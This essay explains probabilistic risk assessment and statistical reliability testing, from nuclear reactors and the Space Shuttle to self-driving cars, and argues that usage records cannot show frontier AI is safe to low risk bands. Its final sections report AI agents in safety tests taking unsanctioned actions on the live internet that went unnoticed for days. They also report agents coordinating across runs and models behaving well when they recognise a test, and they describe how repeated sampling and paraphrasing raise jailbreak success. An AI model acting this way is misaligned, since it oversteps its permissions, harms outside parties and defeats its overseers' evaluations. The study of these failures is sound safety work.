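The study also treated a failure with a known cause as random. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many supposedly independent safety systems. The last four of its eleven relief valves failed after five and a half hours because the operators had used them so often that they ran out of compressed air. Rasmussen's team calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner, using a formula that assumed they were equally likely to fail at any moment. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same formula would give a car that has just run out of petrol after 250 miles a 15% chance of covering 500 miles on the next tank.

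Some errors made the study overestimate risk. It used pessimistic values throughout, as regulators habitually do, and gave operators little credit for improvising, although the Browns Ferry crew had kept the core covered with a pump meant for another purpose. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The study's defenders and critics thus agreed that it was falsely precise, even though they disagreed about the direction of its error. The anti-nuclear group WISE International records that the NRC accepted the Lewis Committee's review and stated that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

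### Core melts in practice

Three accidents have melted the core of a large commercial power reactor: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared them with about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate that Rasmussen's team predicted. Roughly 420 reactors have run in the 12 years since without another core melt, bringing the total to about 20,000 reactor-years and the rate to one per 6,700.

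Three accidents are too few to refute the study. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the expected number of core melts worldwide to date would be one, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The observed rate is also inside the study's stated range. The record is much harder to reconcile with the claim that the study was 12 times too pessimistic. If that correction applied to core melts, the rate would be one in 240,000, and the chance of at least one core melt in all American operation to date would be about 2%.

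The comparison depends on what one counts. In the table, the totals for 20,000 and 5,000 reactor-years are rough estimates.

| What to count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Melted cores worldwide (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents worldwide up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| American commercial reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
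| Accidents from causes that models of the time covered | 1 | 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Defenders of the study can fairly object to counting Chernobyl, because Rasmussen's team analysed American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with different physics and no comparable containment. But excluding reactors on those grounds would also remove most other unusual designs from the reactor-years, and Fukushima would still count because its reactors were of an American type. A stricter critic could add the smaller partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, which would double the number of accidents.

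Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three depends on how the standard defines a failure. A regulator estimating how often accidents happen should count the three meltdowns as one, because the same tsunami caused them all. To estimate the average risk per reactor, the regulator should count all three but not treat them as independent evidence.

The last row of the table agrees exactly with the study's prediction. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known type of risk, and note that some would dispute even that. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments kept the operators from understanding what was happening, which the study had not modelled. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions that were outside the scope of existing analyses. Counting only Fukushima tests whether analysts got the numbers right for the accidents they thought of. A standard needs a count that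 includes the accidents they missed, because the public is exposed to those too.

Another argument for a lower figure is that the industry has fixed the weaknesses behind each accident, so today's reactors are safer than the historical average. This is probably true, but people could have made the same argument in 2010. The absence of core melts since 2014 doesn't settle the question either, because at the old rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years, the chance of no core melt in another 5,000 reactor-years is 37%.

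### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that working engineers put the probability of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

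NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and retired the rest in 2011 after 135 flights. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about one in 68. The chance of at least two losses was 39% if the engineers' estimate of one in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was right.

The managers' figure didn't come from a PRA. NASA was hostile to such calculations at the time, and its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said that "statistics don't count for anything", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). Officials argued that a vehicle with people on board must have a probability of success "very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

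The Shuttle's managers could have seen the risk in the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 25. Feynman thought that a mature design might fail on one flight in 50, or one in 100 with special care, and the Shuttle used two such rockets. The managers instead treated each successful flight as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints, once to a depth of a third of the ring's radius, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood how they behaved.

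NASA later adopted PRA, and near the end of the programme it used its best model to recalculate the risk of each earlier flight. Benjamin and colleagues report that the recalculated risk for the first flight was one in 12. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk fell little over the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed its main sources. At one in 12 per flight, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss was about 12%, so NASA was lucky that the first disaster did not come sooner.

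Most earlier analyses had been more optimistic. One gave between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and a partial PRA in 1998 gave one in 234. An analyst named Weatherwax had estimated one in 35, the closest to the recalculated risk. The recalculation was made with hindsight about how both Shuttles had been lost, so Benjamin removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents and ran the numbers again. The actual risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed PRA could have shown at the time.

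### Why the totals tend to be too low

Omitting a scenario can only make a calculated total too low, because every scenario adds to it. Errors in the inputs may cancel, since some failure rates will be too high and others too low. Suppose the imaginary reactor stands near a river, and a flood once in 10,000 years would knock out the grid, both generators and the steam-driven pump. An analyst who forgets the flood gets 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and better data on the generators would not reveal the mistake. The true figure is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than nine times higher and in the next band up.

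In a report published six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible to prove that a set of trees is complete. An analyst can at most argue that the missing paths add little to the total. Some of the group thought these paths would raise the core-melt estimate by a small multiple at most, since three years of scrutiny had produced no new sequence that doubled it. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that anyone could be confident of a total well below the limit set by experience.

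The main obstacle to using PRA for AI is compiling a complete list of failure modes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that PRA assumes analysts can specify most failure modes in advance, while general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Some researchers are adapting the method, but there are many more ways for people to misuse a language model than for a reactor to lose its cooling.

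The flood is also a common-cause failure, the kind of event for which multiplying probabilities in a PRA most easily gives the wrong result. In the imaginary reactor, contaminated fuel accounts for about 60% of the core-damage frequency, although it is a single line in the fault tree. The fire at Browns Ferry and the tsunami at Fukushima each disabled several safeguards that had seemed independent.

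Human action is hard to model because people do things that no procedure mentions. Analysts can estimate how often an operator will skip a step, since the steps are written down. They have much more trouble predicting when an operator will do something extra, as at Chernobyl. Improvised rescues are equally hard to predict, so leaving out unforeseen actions can make the calculated probability of failure too high as well as too low.

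A PRA also goes out of date when the system changes. An environmental rule led NASA to stop using Freon to apply most of the foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank, and more foam then broke off and hit the vehicle during launch. NASA recalculated the risk of losing the crew and found that this had raised it by about 80%. A foam strike destroyed Columbia in 2003, although that piece came from a part of the tank where NASA still used Freon. Similarly, a PRA of one plant may not fit another. One of the two reactors in the 1975 study had an automatic pump shutdown that made one type of core melt ten times less likely, but many other reactors didn't have it.

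Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for risks that analysts have missed or underrated, and they estimate its size from past programmes.

| System | Actual risk as a multiple of the known risk |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors at the time of the 1975 study | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle before its 25th flight | 5 |
| Space Shuttle before its 87th flight | 3 |
| Early Molniya and Soyuz rockets | 10 |
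| Early Atlas rockets | 3 |
| Early Delta rockets | about 1 |

The Soviet Union developed the Molniya and Soyuz rockets in a great hurry. Delta's engineers started from Thor, an older rocket that had failed on half of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The margin therefore depends on how new the system is and how rushed its development was. If a standard requires 10⁻⁵ per year, a regulator could require a calculated 10⁻⁶ per year for a new design, which is one band stricter. The multiples come from a handful of programmes and a few accidents, so they are only a rough guide even for rockets and reactors. Nobody knows whether a factor of ten would be enough for a technology without such a record.

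### Ranking weaknesses

Many engineers who distrust the total from a PRA still use the PRA to decide what to fix. In the imaginary reactor, for example, separate fuel tanks would remove the common-cause failure and cut the core-damage frequency by about 60%, while making each generator twice as reliable would cut it by only about 30%. If the grid actually fails ten times as often as the analyst assumed, the total is too low by a factor of ten, but separate tanks are still the better improvement because the error affects both options equally.

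The Reactor Safety Study did well by this standard. It identified a check valve as the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and operators fixed the problem in the plants that had it. It also found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors accounted for much of the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine disturbance, which led to a small leak that the operators misread. The NRC now regulates using both calculated probabilities and engineering judgment.

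A ranking still depends on which scenarios are in the model. The 1975 study did not rank fire as an important cause of accidents, even though Browns Ferry had a fire seven months before the final report. A Shuttle PRA in 1981 would have ranked foam strikes low, because the analysts would have used the low probability that people assumed before Columbia.

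## How much failure-free operation a band requires

Engineers can also estimate a failure rate by running the system and counting its failures, without modelling it. The count includes failures from causes no analyst thought of. But rarer failures take proportionally longer to observe, and the lowest bands need far more operation than any manufacturer can complete before deploying a system.

### The rule of three

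If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Testers who have seen no failures in t hours can't conclude that the rate is zero. They can rule out high rates, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed by then. At 95% confidence, they rule out every rate that would have given the system less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The highest rate that remains satisfies

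e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 / t ≈ 3/t.

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.003 per hour. Lowering it to one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years for one unit.

| Claimed maximum rate per hour | Hours needed with no failures | Time for one unit | Hours needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 4,700 |
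| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 47,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 470,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 4.7 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 470 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 4.7 billion |

A single failure during the test raises the total hours required by 58%, and two failures more than double them. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the hours by about half, from 3/t to 4.6/t, while moving one band down the table multiplies them by ten.

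The hours can be spread across several units, but even 10,000 units running continuously would need 34 years to reach 3 billion. The imaginary fleet of 5,000 airplanes in the earlier example would fly 450 million hours. If no airplane ever suffered the failure in question, those hours would support a claim of 10⁻⁸ per hour but not 10⁻⁹.

A system's true failure rate also has to be far below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 billion hours without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 28 times lower.

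The same rule applies to failures per demand, so 30,000 failure-free demands support a claim of 10⁻⁴ per demand. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

### When the rule holds

The 3/t limit is valid only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match real use, the testers notice every failure, and the system stays the same.

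Independence means that each hour of testing provides new evidence. If a thousand copies of a program replay the same recorded day, they run for 24,000 hours in total, but they all receive the same inputs, so the testers learn no more than they would from running one copy for 24 hours. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider independence an approximation at best for self-driving car software, because successive decisions can depend on one another.

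The test must also follow the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. Suppose a fault causes an accident in one of every 1,000 foggy hours, and 1% of hours are foggy, so the true rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour. Testers in a city without fog could run the system for 3 million hours, see no accident and claim a rate of 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that nobody knew how to describe the stress an environment puts on software, so a reliability figure measured in one environment couldn't be converted into a figure for another.

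If testers notice only one failure in ten, t hours with no recorded failures give a limit of 30/t instead of 3/t. Failures can be hard to recognise even in a complete recording. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor that brakes when it judges the car's planned path to be dangerous. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To tell which, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it.

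Records can also be too coarse. In one of Salako and Muhammad's illustrations, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by braking unnecessarily and two by missing a danger. A log that lists only "four failures" doesn't show how many were missed dangers. They find that attempts to use such data cautiously can still produce dangerously optimistic claims.

Finally, after a system is changed, testers can count its earlier failure-free hours only if they have a reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software.

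### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 applied these limits to safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A system that just meets this requirement will run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait is still 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on measuring whether systems meet it, and found neither "very appealing."

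Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely a system is to keep working after a period without failures. They began from near-ignorance by treating every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. After t failure-free hours, the plausibility of a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt), since high rates make the clean record unlikely. Averaging over all the rates gives the probability that the system survives another s hours:

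t / (t + s).

If s equals t, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and about a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. To have a 95% chance of completing a mission without failing, it must first have run without failing for 19 times the length of the mission.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this starting point is unrealistic, because developers usually know something about their software before they test it. They therefore worked out what an assessor would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor has to start with a probability of 46%, which the test raises to only 50%.

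They thought very low targets were meaningful, because even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, failures add up over a large fleet. They concluded that a manufacturer could build a system that meets this target, but nobody would know it had done so until the system had been in service for a very long time.

### Why faster tests and better models gain little

Running the software faster than real time can shorten the wait. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for their ten-hour mission if each test lasted a tenth of a second. Software that gets one input a day in real use would need about 1.3 years of testing, because each test would stand in for a day of operation. Flight-control software gets at least ten inputs a second, so the tests would run no faster than the flight and would still take 1.14 million years.

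Accelerated testing is useful for some emergency shutdown functions, which act only on rare demands. Engineers could simulate 30,000 varied demands in a reasonable time and, if none caused a failure, support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines never assumed a lower probability for safety-critical software.

Cheap computing has weakened part of the 1993 argument. A million copies running in a data centre would accumulate 10 billion hours in a little over a year. But the testers would need 10 billion hours of realistic, varied inputs and a reliable way to check the outputs. A simulator produces only the situations its designers built into it, so it can miss the same unforeseen events as a probabilistic risk assessment.

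Reliability growth models use a program's fault history to predict its reliability after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs. But developers have to find a fault before they can repair it, and the 23rd fault would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years. The quickest of the six programs they examined would have needed 45,000 years.

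The gains slow down because frequent faults tend to appear first, which is also the reasoning behind Bishop's formula. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A growth model can help a developer plan further testing, but its prediction can't replace testing the final version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that every version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing.

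A third proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let them vote on each output. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Suppose that each version fails once in a million executions and the system executes once a second. If the failures are independent, the probability of a system failure in one hour is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸.

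If the versions always fail in overlapping pairs, the probability of failure could be as high as about 10⁻², a million times worse. The claim therefore depends on the versions failing independently, and experiments have contradicted that assumption. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

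One reason different versions of a program fail together more often than they would by chance is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7% of those and never on the rest, then each version fails on 0.07% of all inputs, close to the average in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on about one input in 2 million, but in this example they fail together on about one in 20,000.

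Testers can't solve this by measuring how often the versions fail together, because joint failures are the rare events they were trying not to wait for. If joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show none, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, separate versions improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests.

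### Adding prior belief conservatively

If testing alone can't show that a system meets a band, assessors have to combine it with other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. In Bayesian statistics, they start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. But few assessors can defend a complete prior. An assessor may have good grounds to be 90% confident that the rate is below some limit, but no idea how to distribute the remaining 10% over higher rates. If she picks a curve because it is convenient, her result may depend mostly on that choice.

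Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this choice. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method finds, among all the complete priors that fit them, the one that gives the least favourable result. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied it to the question of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, which Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation had asked in 2016.

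In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low takes 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death, the same figure Kalra and Paddock give.

Zhao and colleagues' assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. In the least favourable case, a good car is exactly 100 times safer, and a bad car is only just more dangerous than a human, since that is the bad car that would take longest to expose. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good. She wants to reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply her odds by 19/9. Each mile without a death favours the good car slightly, and after n miles the odds have grown by a factor of e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × n). The required distance is

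n = ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, considerably more than their figure.

One death raises the required mileage from 275 million to 435 million under the rule of three, but from 69 million to about 1.6 billion under Zhao and colleagues' formula. The second increase is larger because the 90% belief was that the car is *at least* 100 times safer than a human, so it could be nearly perfect, and a death is very strong evidence against a nearly perfect car. The method also never supports a claim stronger than the original belief, so however far this car drives, the assessor can't conclude that it is 1,000 times safer than a human.

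Most of the final confidence again comes from the prior. The 69 million miles raise confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who began at 95% would not need to drive at all. The calculation is therefore convincing only if the 90% is well supported. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car and contains no machine learning. Engineers could verify such a subsystem by conventional methods, then check what fraction of similarly verified systems turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

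Past successes are weak evidence for such a strong belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who started out knowing nothing about the method should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes in a row. Confirming by driving that even one earlier car was 100 times safer than a human would take about 27 billion miles without a death. In practice, the belief has to rest on an analysis of the design, and an assessor who doubts that analysis should not accept the 69 million.

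Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to a new software version or a new city. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles and its developer releases an update. If the assessor is certain that the update is no worse, she needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, she needs another 19 million miles without a death. If she is 80% sure, she needs another 170 million, which is more than the original test required.

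### Self-driving cars in 2026

Self-driving cars now provide a test of these calculations. When Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously. By the end of June 2026, it had driven over 270 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

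Waymo also publishes crash rates by severity. Its figures to March 2026 cover 220.6 million miles. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and the upper limits extend the rule of three to the number of crashes in each row.

| Crash severity | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per mile | 95% upper limit | Human rate per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 156 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
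| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 66 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first two rows have enough crashes to place their rates firmly between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per mile. Only three crashes caused serious injury or death, but even the upper limit for that rate is less than a sixth of the human rate and lies between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per mile.

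The evidence for deaths alone is weaker so far. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, so the table doesn't show deaths separately. If there had been no deaths in the 270 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, just above the human figure of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. With one death, it would be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, if deaths occur at a rate consistent with that claim.

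Injuries are much more common than deaths, but the injury rate can be used to infer the death rate only if the same fraction of injury crashes is fatal for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's mix of crashes is different. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 95% fewer airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 42% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. The overall reduction also grows with severity, from 82% for any injury to 94% for serious injury or death. This suggests that Waymo does even better on deaths, but it is weaker evidence than a count of deaths.

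The conditions for the 3/t limit hold only roughly. Waymo has changed its software and is introducing a new vehicle, so no single version has driven 270 million miles. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and the cities in the data have no significant snow, so a crash in a Denver snowstorm would belong to a different operational profile. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Detection is better than usual because American regulators require companies to report even minor crashes, but Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in the serious-injury category if it can't get the police report in time.

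The record looks more modest when measured per hour. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles is 13.5 million hours. Even with no failures, that supports a limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 band. Supporting the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 60 billion failure-free miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would need another 300 years to reach that total.

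Waymo built up this record while carrying passengers, and most evidence about rare failures likewise comes from systems already in use. Salako and Muhammad describe work that turns this into a method. A company deploys a few cars first and adds more as the conservative estimate of the failure rate falls. Early passengers take the greatest risk per mile, but there are few of them.

Gradual deployment offers less protection against many cars failing at once. For example, a faulty update could make cars across the fleet crash on the same day and kill more than 50 people. Because all the cars would share the fault, each update counts as one trial, however many miles the fleet then drives. If a company had released 100 updates without such a disaster, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 3% on the probability of one per update.

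## Why tests of frontier AI do not reach the low bands

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each of them used it just once a week, there would be about 52 billion uses a year. Suppose that a year passes and none of these uses causes a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe is then

3 / 52 billion ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per use.

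This is 17 times lower than aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so one year without a catastrophic failure might seem to put ChatGPT well inside the lowest band.

The mistake is in the exposure unit. A plane crash mostly harms the people on board, so a passenger cares about the risk per flight. A global catastrophe would also harm people who had never used ChatGPT, and what matters to them is the risk per year. Over a year, the limit comes to

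52 billion × 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 3 catastrophes.

The yearly limit does not depend on the number of uses. Ten times as many users would mean ten times as many uses, but the limit per use would be ten times lower, so the yearly limit would still be 3.

Only more years without a catastrophe can lower the upper limit on the yearly rate. ChatGPT has been available for almost four years, which puts the limit at about 0.75 catastrophes per year. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. An aircraft manufacturer can shorten such a wait by flying thousands of airplanes at once, but this isn't possible for global catastrophes because there is only one world to observe.

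Nobody thinks AI causes anything like 0.75 catastrophes a year, but that belief does not come from the usage record. As in Zhao and colleagues' work on self-driving cars, a much lower figure would mostly reflect what the assessor believed beforehand.

Billions of uses support low upper limits on the probability of harms that stay within one conversation and that the user notices, such as an answer in the wrong language. For other harms, even the limit per use is doubtful because frontier AI does not meet the conditions that the rule of three requires.

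### How the statistical conditions fail

The rule works only if someone notices every failure. If a model helped someone design a weapon last month, the attack might come years later, and investigators might never learn that a model was involved. A model that has been on the market for six months will therefore almost always have no known cases of this kind of misuse, even if some have occurred.

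Harm can go unnoticed even in a laboratory. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered that some of the AI agents it was testing (systems that carry out a task in many steps on their own) had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published the next month, the agents' actions began on 25 July and the security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The team was relying on general monitoring because AISI had not built live monitoring for this test. AISI is now auditing its earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

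Test conditions should also match real use, which for AI includes users who deliberately search for failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, its answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request. Even for the best of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

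A change of wording can matter as much as repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer one of the original requests harmfully with probability 5 × 10⁻¹², but one of its paraphrases with probability 1.5 × 10⁻³. The first figure is too low for them to have checked by direct sampling. But even if the true value were one in a million, the paraphrase would be 1,500 times more likely to get a harmful answer, a difference of three bands.

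An average success rate can't show how quickly persistence pays off. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each harmful request its own success probability, which it draws from a flexible curve called a beta distribution. With curve parameters α and β, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

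where B is the beta function. In the earlier example of a classifier that misses 1% of dangerous requests, every attempt had the same chance, and 100 attempts gave a 63% chance of success. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average success rate is still 1%, but most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed often. Now 100 attempts work for only 22% of requests, and 10,000 attempts for about half. A tester who reports only the 1% hasn't distinguished between these two cases.

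Copies of a model are not independent, because they share faults and can act together. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind. The runs were meant to be separate trials, but one run changed what could happen in the next. Testing one copy at a time also can't reveal a failure that requires many copies. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) notes that the behaviour of interacting AI systems is hard to predict from each system in isolation.

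The system also has to stay the same while it builds up a record, and AI models change within months. If a company replaces its model every three months, no version builds up a record longer than a quarter of a year, which supports an upper limit no lower than 3 / 0.25 = 12 catastrophes per year. The records of earlier models add little, because a more capable model may be able to do harm that its predecessors could not. AISI, for example, judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that engineers can't use standard calculations of the mean time between failures for AI, because developers keep changing the model and the model can fail in new ways.

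Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Valves and airplanes don't do this, so the older standards have no rule for it. The tester usually doesn't know what percentage of tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises 90% and always behaves well in those. A tester who sees 30,000 clean tests will claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴, but only 3,000 of the tests provided any evidence, and they support a limit of 10⁻³. If the model recognises every test, the clean tests provide no evidence, however many there are.

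Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, since an agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise may do things it would not do to real people. AISI has not been able to establish how far the agents in its tests believed the exercise was fictional, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

### Misbehaviour that a company can count

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a method that avoids some of these problems. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the older model's answer, and has the new model generate another. It then searches the new answers for misbehaviour and calculates how often each type occurs. The requests come from real users, so the test resembles real use and gives the model few signs that it is being tested. After release, OpenAI can measure the same rates in new conversations to check its forecast.

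OpenAI tried to forecast how often its models would misbehave after release, using four models in its GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could see any usage data. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten, according to the news site AlgeriaTech.

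These are good results, and most of the forecasts would fall in the right band or the one next to it. But AlgeriaTech also reports that the method can't reliably find behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles 2 billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur 10,000 times a day. The method's lower limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per message is therefore still much too high to count as "rare" for a catastrophic failure.

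The replayed conversations were also with the older model, so evaluators can't learn from them what people would ask of a more capable one, or what an attacker would try after a first refusal. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get the conversations because they are private. For now, this prevents independent assessors from repeating the measurement, which they must be able to do for a band to count as measurable.

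### A measured rate from AISI's tests

AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and the agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that any of them led to real-world harm.

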